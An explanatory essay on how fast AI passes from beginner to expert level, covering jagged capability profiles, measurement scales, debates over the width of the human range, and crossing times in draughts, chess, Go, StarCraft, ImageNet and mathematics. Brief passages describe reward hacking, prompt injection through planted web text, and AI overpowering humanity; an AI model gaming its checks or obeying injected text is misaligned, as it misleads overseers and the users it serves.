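# How quickly AI passes through the human range of ability, and what weaknesses it may keep on the way

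## What does it mean for AI to pass through the human range?

The human range on a task runs from the performance of a beginner to that of the best living expert. The crossing time is the calendar time artificial intelligence (AI) takes to get from the bottom of that range to the top. Past crossing times differ widely. AI Impacts (2020), a group that researches the future of AI, found that AI took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play at English draughts. AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

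How long AI takes to cross the human range in future matters because it affects how long people would live with AI that is useful but not yet dominant. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?*, an online discussion, is concerned with the interval between AI capable enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence. Some people expect almost no interval. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects their reasoning, which is that human brains share one design, so human intelligence must be a thin slice of all possible intelligence, and AI will pass through it "in a blink".

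A system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than every human. Chess programs are superhuman at chess but can do nothing else. Superintelligence is a much stronger condition. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defined it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

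An intermediate system falls well short of either bar. It matches or beats skilled people at many tasks but is still worse than them at some important ones. Morris and colleagues proposed finer grades in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

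### The jagged profile

AI systems do not move through those percentiles evenly. One system can be far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others, which is known as a jagged profile. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites as its most direct evidence. In the experiment, AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

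AI therefore reaches human level at different times on different tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) collects examples. In late 2023, experts with doctoral training scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, the best models had passed the experts. Robots, by contrast, succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks in figures from 2026. Even within one kind of work, the comparison can depend on the time allowed. On a set of AI research problems, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32.

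Lists of what AI cannot do also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, recorded broad expert agreement that general-purpose AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently, do useful housework through a robot, or solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. The item on mathematics was out of date within the year, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues list among the products of AI. Planning has been slower to improve. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates that language and memory for facts are among the strongest abilities of several current systems, and that planning actions and keeping track of objects are among the weakest.

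Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, draw the more radical conclusion that AI may never go through a phase of being humanlike overall. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to weight them, so any single ranking of minds rests on an arbitrary choice. They also argue that one absurd mistake doesn't prove a system unintelligent. Their example is the adversarial input, which someone has chosen to make a system fail, such as a photograph that a program mislabels because of changes too slight for a person to see. People have optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence. This is a fair point about how to rate a system, but anyone who relies on the system is still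 at risk, since an opponent who finds a blind spot can use it however high the overall rating.

Researchers can still date when AI passed particular levels of human ability. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* does this by including groups of people in a statistical ranking of AI models, treating each group as another model. On technical and scientific tests, the leading models passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025.

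Experts ranked above the average human only when 8 of the 38 tests were left out, mainly common-sense ones that people find easy. With all 38 included, the average human ranked higher, largely because researchers had tested ordinary people on the common-sense questions and specialists on the scientific ones. The human scores are also imprecise. Two groups of doctoral-level experts scored 69.7% and 81.2% on the same selection of GPQA questions, a gap wide enough to change the date on which a model is said to have reached expert level.

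### From language model to agent

Part of the unevenness comes from how developers build these systems. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections so that the network predicts the next piece of text more accurately. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

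Post-training then prepares the model for use. Developers give it worked examples to imitate, and they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outcomes. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

Automatic checks work only on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can test quickly. Only experts or later events can show how well a judgement task, such as choosing which line of research to pursue, was done. Reasoning systems, models that learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, have recently brought marked progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where a checker can verify the steps. But a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing what the task was for, which researchers call reward hacking.

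A language model by itself only produces output in reply to input. Developers turn it into a language-model agent by adding software, called a harness, that lets it act in steps. The harness gives the model a goal and a set of tools, carries out the action the model writes (such as running a program or opening a web page), feeds back the result and calls the model again. This loop lets the agent attempt long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps and in which early choices limit later ones. It also brings in material from strangers, so someone can plant text in a web page that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

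### Three meanings of "quickly"

The simplest measure of speed is the calendar time between two fixed levels of performance. According to Margondai and colleagues, AI usually takes one to two years to go from well below expert level to at or above it on bounded tasks with clear answers.

Another measure is how much research effort and computing power developers use to get between the same two marks. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms need about a third of the computation for the same result. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10.

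A crossing that takes two years at that rate requires a hundredfold increase in effective compute. If spending stopped growing while the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase, and so the same crossing, would take about three years. The crossing could instead take less time if AI took over AI research and each advance sped up the next, a process that writers since the 1960s have called an intelligence explosion.

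A third measure is economic growth. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of "slow takeoff" that AI Impacts quotes. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%, compared with about 3% today. Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, so a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could be moderate by Bostrom's.

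The alternative has little historical precedent. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over one four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

Economic speed can differ from the other two. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy in which AI drives one part but not the other. The AI part may improve gradually for years while it is too small to affect the total, then quickly overtake the rest. Total output would then change suddenly even though technical progress had been slow. The reverse is also possible, because employers may take years to reorganise around a machine that has already passed the expert mark. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a system's effect on the world depends not only on what it can do but also heavily on how people design the environment in which it works.

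### The missing vertical axis

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a good scale for measuring AI ability over time. To speak of steady or accelerating progress, one needs an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Test scores don't provide such a scale. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be silly to call the first person 50% better.

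For example, a model's score might rise from 50% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next. The last column below uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Rise in score | Points gained | Cut in errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 40 | fivefold | 2.2 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | tenfold | 2.4 |

On the same data, progress in the second year slowed sharply if measured in points, sped up if measured in errors, and hardly changed if measured in log-odds. Which measure matters depends on the use. For an autopilot, Lewis notes, perhaps only the last fraction of a per cent matters; for scientific discovery, a system that succeeds occasionally may already be transformative.

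More elaborate measures of capability also depend on a choice of scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index with the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the test's difficulty, and a score of 88% puts it two units above. This three-unit gap depends on the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well.

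Lewis considers that choice a fairly minor problem because it doesn't change the broad picture. A worse problem is that people write new tests to suit the models available at the time. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning systems appeared, but new reasoning tests appeared at about the same time. Lewis suspects, but does not claim to have shown, that these tests account for some of the acceleration.

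The axis could also be the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon has real units, but Lewis finds that it gives odd results as a measure of ability. It rose from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so the gain from one version to the next would be larger than all the field's progress up to Opus 4.5.

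The objection doesn't rule out every measure. Scores still rank systems roughly, which is enough to say that a model passed a specified human score on a given test in a given month, so crossing times are still meaningful. The effort spent on a crossing can still be measured in money and computation, and Christiano's definition still works because it compares amounts of output. Lewis thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary available.

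Forecasts depend more on the choice of scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extends a straight line on its scale to predict that models will match the very best human performers on technical tests by October 2027. Stretching parts of the scale would bend the line and change that date, even if everything on the scale stayed in the same order.

The hardest claims to support are those that compare distances, such as the claims that AI has become twice as capable, that its progress slowed as it approached expert level, or that the human range is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says there is no good global metric for comparing ability across different organisms, but still offers evidence about the width of the range. Lewis allows for some comparisons of this kind, because people can often tell that one gap is much larger than another even when they cannot measure either.

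## Is the human range narrow compared with what machines can reach?

The best-known case for a narrow human range is *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Albert Einstein near its left-hand end, the last two side by side, and continues far to the right. People usually picture a shorter line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right".

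Bostrom used this picture in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue about speed. As *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* summarises his argument, the gap between the least and most able people looks large to us but may be small on the whole spectrum of possible minds, so AI may pass through it much sooner than people would guess. AISafety.info, an introductory website, still uses a version of this argument, based on an analogy with physical size. Humans occupy a small window in the range of sizes found in the universe, and if the same is true of intelligence, AI would probably "zoom past that window quickly".

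### From similar brains to a short crossing

The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are nearly identical in design, so the most and least able people differ only by small adjustments.
2. Evolution turned an ape into a human quickly, and the differences among humans are much smaller than the difference between humans and apes.
3. Taking a mind from the bottom of the human range to the top therefore needs little design work.
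4. So once AI reaches the bottom of the range, it will soon be at the top.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander used hypothetical dates to illustrate how quickly AI could pass through a narrow human range. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

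Yudkowsky supported the first step by pointing out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the original discussion appeared, replied that mice have them too. If shared parts were enough to make two minds close, a mouse's mind would also be close to Einstein's, so the argument has to rest on how much design work separates one mind from another.

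Another reader, Anna Salamon, suggested using two scales, one for the effort needed to design a mind and one for what the mind can accomplish. The distance from chimpanzee to human is obviously far greater than the distance between any two humans when measured by design effort, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is less obvious when measured by accomplishment, since neither the chimpanzee nor the village idiot has contributed anything to physics.

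Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two lines would look very different. He replied that anyone can exaggerate Einstein's lead by choosing a scale such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. If one copy of Einstein spent his life in an asylum and another did physics, their achievements would differ enormously although their brains were the same. His reply clarifies what the diagram was meant to show, but it weakens the link to crossing times, because researchers measure those by performance on tasks, which can vary widely even among minds of similar design.

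The move from the third step to the fourth has a gap of its own. It assumes that AI developers will find the same things hard, in the same proportions, as evolution did. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the growth rate of a system's intelligence as a ratio. The numerator is optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and the denominator is recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. The crossing time T then follows:

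T = ∫ R(I) / O(I) dI

Here I is intelligence, R is recalcitrance, O is optimisation power, and the integral runs from the bottom of the human range to the top. The width of the range affects only the limits of the integral. A range one unit wide takes ten years to cross if each unit of progress takes ten years, while a range fifty units wide takes just over four years if each unit takes a month. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same objection without the mathematics: the human range may well be narrow, but that doesn't mean AI will cross it quickly.

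AISafety.info gives the example of chess and Go, where AI took only years to get from matching the best players to being far stronger than them. This doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only the time AI took to pull away from the top of the human range. Getting from the bottom of the range to the top took about fifty years in chess.

### Room above the best humans

The claim that machines could go far beyond people is easier to defend. There is some room above the best person if a possible system would outperform them, and showing this requires only a ranking, not a measure of how much better the system would be. It is harder to say how much room there is.

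Yudkowsky expects machines to go far beyond the human range, mainly because evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat. People can use that brain for physics, but only inefficiently. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in one's head takes full concentration and trillions of synapses firing, while a pocket calculator does it instantly.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is the most detailed study of the question. It begins with a serious objection, that a mind far better than ours might gain little. Intelligence is useful largely because it lets an agent predict which actions will work, and some things are very hard to predict. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow as a forecast extends further ahead, and for many kinds of prediction, predicting further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

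Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no sign that people are close to them. Part of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events. It scored entrants on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, with random guessing earning 0.5. At the end of the first year the best entrants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the other forecasters 0.37. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most of them had no special expertise in the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so Sotala infers that they can't have considered vastly more factors than everyone else.

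People simulating a situation in their heads tend to manage about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. A machine could consider many more. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, though combining very different kinds of model in a single simulation would take much more computing power.

Sotala also cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. It suggests that extra ability still helps people achieve more near the top of the human range. The table gives the share of each group that reached each goal, where Sotala reports it.

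| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts and give them to whoever ranks highest, so a slight advantage in ability can make a large difference to who gets one. Patents are less competitive, but they too go to whoever is first.

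The biological argument is stronger. The birth canal limits the size of the head, the brain's energy use limits the number of cells, and neurons send signals slowly. As a brain grows, wiring also takes up a larger share of its volume. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level human biology allows.

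Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the more one knows, the harder it is to learn more. Sotala also expects sharply diminishing returns at some point, but nobody knows where that point is. Returns may even have been diminishing all along while remaining large enough for evolution to keep favoring bigger brains.

Sotala is much more tentative about speed, concluding only that a rapid rise can't be ruled out. Progress could be very fast if it required little more than scaling up what had brought AI to roughly human level, for example by running bigger simulations, but it would be slower if it needed new ideas.

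### Grace's broken machines

In a reply for AI Impacts, Katja Grace disputes the inference that, because human brains are similar, it should take little design work to get AI from the bottom of the human range to the top. She imagines someone who owns a yard full of rocket cars that look much alike but have very different top speeds. The owner is building another car from scratch, and it can't yet keep up with even the slowest of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, the owner expects that once the new car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best.

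But the slowest rocket car is slow because its fuel tank is broken. It already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, and an afternoon of repairs would make it fast. The home-made car contains none of that work and may be two centuries behind. Similarly, a person of low ability may have a damaged copy of a very good design, while an AI that performs no better may have a poor design that is working perfectly.

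Grace adds that the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one. AI has long been able to do more than a dead person, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

There is also a biological reason to expect people to differ widely in intelligence. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, the balance between these two processes determines how widely people vary, whether a better brain is easy to design or nearly impossible. Grace notes that the spread would still be evidence about this difficulty if the harm from a typical mutation tended to match the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human, but nobody has shown that it does.

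This removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but gives no reason to think it will take long. The analogy even suggests how AI could cross quickly. If a single fault were holding back an otherwise excellent system, fixing it might take the system from the bottom of the range to the top in one go.

### Why the range might be wide

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw the histories Grace had collected, in which computers took decades to get from mediocre to outstanding human performance in one field after another. In his 2017 essay, he tries to reconcile the argument with those histories.

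He likes Grace's explanation based on mutations but thinks it doesn't solve the main puzzle. It explains why people differ, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

Perhaps, then, people are bad at the tasks on which researchers have compared them with machines. The brain does complicated calculations whenever someone catches a ball, but most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only the game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build a painfully slow one out of the game's blocks. A weak chess player may be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has found how to use more of its power. Weak human chess would then be close to the worst chess possible, and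 the human range would cover nearly the whole scale. But this doesn't explain why self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, because driving relies on abilities that evolution did build in, such as recognising objects and moving around them.

Another possibility is that the machines were never at a human level. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. Such a mix of strengths and weaknesses can average out to something that looks human. Alexander thought it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good answer, which is that people arrange contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, so there are none in compiling spreadsheets.

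The last explanation is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is enormous. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals, on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far cleverer than any chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. If an AI project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. It would spend more than 37 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein.

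The evidence for such a scale is thin. Alexander uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The quotient rises fivefold from mouse to chimpanzee and only threefold from chimpanzee to human, but the absolute increase is larger from chimpanzee to human (5 against 2). He also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is not much smaller than the difference between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's brain, which is at most about 500 cubic centimetres. But brain size is a poor guide to ability. Sotala cites an average correlation of 0.4 between them, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability.

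If the human range is wide, AI that advanced steadily would take a long time to cross it. Alexander points out a more alarming implication, which is that evolution would have produced a gigantic increase in intelligence in a short time. That suggests intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He admits that the AI of the time didn't behave like this, since each improvement to a chess program or a self-driving car took a lot of work.

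### Small changes near genius level

People differ enormously in what they can accomplish, and *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) treats this as grounds for expecting sudden progress in AI. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid), and published special relativity. Yet his brain had much the same design as other physicists' brains and hadn't had several times as much training. The paper concludes that, near the top of the human range, a small change in how a mind is built can greatly increase what it can do. An AI that reached this level might therefore leap ahead even without improving itself. Forecasts based only on training computation would miss such a leap.

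The essay's readers raised two good objections. One is that Einstein's achievements are strong evidence of his lead over his rivals but weak evidence of his absolute ability. Someone only slightly better than everyone else would still make the next discoveries first and get the credit for all of them. The essay offers a partial answer. Most physicists went on rejecting light quanta for years after Einstein published the idea, which suggests that his lead was more than narrow.

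The other objection is that evolution may have left large improvements in abstract physics only a small adjustment away, because the skill was little use to early humans, and that Einstein happened to be born with some of them. John von Neumann, the better mathematician, is said to have envied Einstein's intuition for physics, which suggests that their brains were tuned differently. AI developers already tune their systems hard for mathematics and abstract reasoning, so they should have fewer easy gains left. They could still be surprised by a task that nobody had thought to tune a system for.

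Because there are so few geniuses to use as evidence, the argument shows only that a leap near the top of the range is possible. It also fits Salamon's distinction between design and accomplishment better than Yudkowsky's diagram, since it works only if Einstein is close to other people in design and far from them in accomplishment.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In September 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the last few years had proved the chart with the "tiny gap" completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and partly blamed youthful idealism. But he wrote that this was one of the few points on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. The stretch was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. Arguably AI had reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models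 from 2024.

The reply started an argument about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some readers had always taken the 2008 essay to be about the vast space above Einstein, and they couldn't see how the progress of chatbots counted against that. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but still believed there was vast room above Einstein.

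Others thought that five years was a much bigger miss than he admitted. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had predicted that AI capability would at some point jump within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A former colleague remembered expecting AI to go from nearly useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Progress has been slow by that standard. But much of the older debate was about how AI would advance once it was far more capable than any system of 2025, so the record of chatbots doesn't test it directly.

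Other readers thought he had conceded too much, because a few years is still fast. One said the curve would be almost vertical even with another ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs. Another pointed out that until late 2024 the best language models could barely reason, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In mathematics, events have since supported this view. OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations came, as Mukunda notes, just three years (4% of AI's history) after the company had described its models as good at grade-school maths.

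Mathematics is only one ability, though, and AI's abilities are uneven, so when it reached either of Yudkowsky's levels depends on which abilities one counts. Some readers also suspected that the pace resulted from developers training language models largely on human examples, and that another kind of AI might still cross the human range very quickly.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Yudkowsky's argument holds up much better on direction than on speed. Machines have room to surpass the best humans, and nothing suggests that AI will stall at the top of the human range. But the similarity of human brains is almost no evidence about speed. AISafety.info reasonably expects the step from human-level to superintelligent AI to take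 "years, not centuries", but the support for this comes from the growth of investment and computing power and from how fast AI has advanced so far. Taking that step in days or weeks would need some additional cause, and AISafety.info considers the most important one to be AI that contributes to its own development.

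## How long did AI take to cross the range in games, images and mathematics?

Past crossings of the human range are better evidence about speed than the similarity of human brains. In October 2020, AI Impacts published case studies that date when machines reached the bottom and top of the human range on each task, or the closest skill levels the researchers could find.

| Task | Bottom mark | Top mark | Crossing time |
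|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 years |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 years |

In the four games, machines spent decades at levels where some people could beat them and others could not. AI crossed the human range quickly only in labelling photographs. These times depend on where the researchers set the top and bottom of the range, and the evidence for the bottom is mostly poor.

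### Where the marks come from

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television. Nobody knows how well it played. The main evidence of its skill is that IBM's share price rose fifteen points around when the company showed the program to its shareholders. A firmer starting date is 1962, when Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. Starting from that game would shorten the crossing to 32 years.

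The date when AI passed the best human player is doubtful too. In 1994 the checkers program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without having won a match against Tinsley, so it had come close to the best player but had not clearly passed him.

Early Go programs didn't enter tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years.

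AI's crossing of the human range in Go ended in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A three-game match can't establish who is stronger, but Grace gets round this by comparing two versions of AlphaGo. In October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, or about eight to one. Even if the May version would have lost to Ke Jie by eight games to one in the long run, the October version should have been his equal. Some program was therefore very likely better than him by the end of 2017, leaving aside the flaws that people later found in superhuman Go programs.

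The StarCraft figure doesn't describe a complete crossing. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), Korzekwa bases the bottom mark on private conversations with people who write StarCraft-playing programs. They thought a program could have beaten a recent learner at any time since the game came out in 1998. The top mark is the 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar in December 2018 over the professional player MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings. That match was also played on the sequel, StarCraft II, while the bottom mark is for the original game.

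Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). DeepMind then limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move the camera around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, this version did better than 99.8% of players, though not the very best.

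ImageNet has the opposite problem, since its top mark is probably too low. A person or program makes five guesses about what a photograph shows and is right if any of them is correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports the scores of five people, the researchers and some friends, who tried the task with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, a neural network, beat the median in 2012 by getting 84.7% right. The top mark of 94.9% comes from the better of two people who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. A Microsoft network beat it in 2015 with 95.5%.

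Changing the beginner level makes little difference. The worst of the five people had an error rate of 26%, about the same as the winning program of 2011, so using that person as the beginner would add only a year. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, defines beginner level as twice the trained person's error rate and superhuman level as half of it. By that measure, AI took four years to cross the range, from 2013 to 2017.

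The top mark matters more, because nobody labels ImageNet photographs competitively and so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after ten years of practice. The three years cover only the range from a casual attempt to the performance of someone with modest training, whereas the chess figure extends to the world champion. Before that, AI had needed at least 14 years of work on image classification to reach the casual level.

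### Chess in Elo points

Chess is the only one of these tasks with a good scale running through the human range and beyond it. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings into a predicted result. If D is a player's lead in points, the expected share of the points from a game, counting a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A given Elo lead produces the same expected score whether the players are weak or strong. For a lead of 100 points, that score is 64%. Part of Lewis's objection to test scores therefore doesn't apply to Elo ratings.

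AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at 800 and the highest recorded human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A program was rated about 800 in 1957. Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 in 2006, and the best program had reached 3558 by July 2020.

| Stretch | Points gained | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 2902 (1957–2006) | 2,102 | 49 | 43 |
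| 2902 to 3558 (2006–2020) | 656 | 14 | 47 |

Progress was about 9% faster above the human range than inside it, but the data are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced diagram shows a program above 1000 points in about 1950. Using that figure would lower the rate inside the human range to 34 points a year. If programs had first reached 800 points in 1967, the rate would have been 54. The Swedish association that rates chess programs also relies mainly on games between programs, so its points may not match human players' ratings exactly.

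Within those limits, chess programs didn't improve noticeably faster or slower as they passed the best humans. In 2006 Rybka's rating was only 20 points above the record Carlsen later set, for an expected score of 53%. By 2020 the lead had grown to 676 points and the expected score to 98%. Programs had improved steadily for half a century, but the question of whether a human champion could still win was settled within a few years.

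The end date of the crossing also depends on what counts as passing the best human. If Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov counts, the crossing took 40 years. AI Impacts puts the end at 2006 because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating.

### Mathematics up to the Olympiad

Language models have crossed much of the human range in mathematics since 2021, far faster than programs did in chess or Go. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A typical problem is to work out how many cans of drink are left over after a party. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

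Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their results and estimated that a model trained in the ordinary way would need 10^16 parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections, to solve 80% of the problems. That is about 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in OpenAI's largest model at the time.

OpenAI's *grade school math* describes a system in which one model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the one it rated highest. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. The system relied heavily on human help, including thousands of worked solutions and a calculator for the arithmetic. Even so, it scored 55% on a set of problems on which a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

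Contest problems were much harder for AI. In *researchers find that large language models struggle with math*, VentureBeat reported that models solved between 2.9% and 6.9% of MATH, a new collection of such problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working by hand for an hour, solved 18 out of a sample of 20 and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) suggested that even 40% would be impressive for a machine.

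The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who must prove their answers to six problems worth seven points each. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that about a twelfth of competitors win gold, and that 11 of the 34 people awarded a Fields Medal since 1990 had won gold at the Olympiad. A gold medal is therefore far above most adults' ability but below the top of the human range, which lies in research.

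In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for them and translate the proofs back, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a version of Google's Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. It scored 35 points and won gold, though people had given it a selection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on Olympiad questions.

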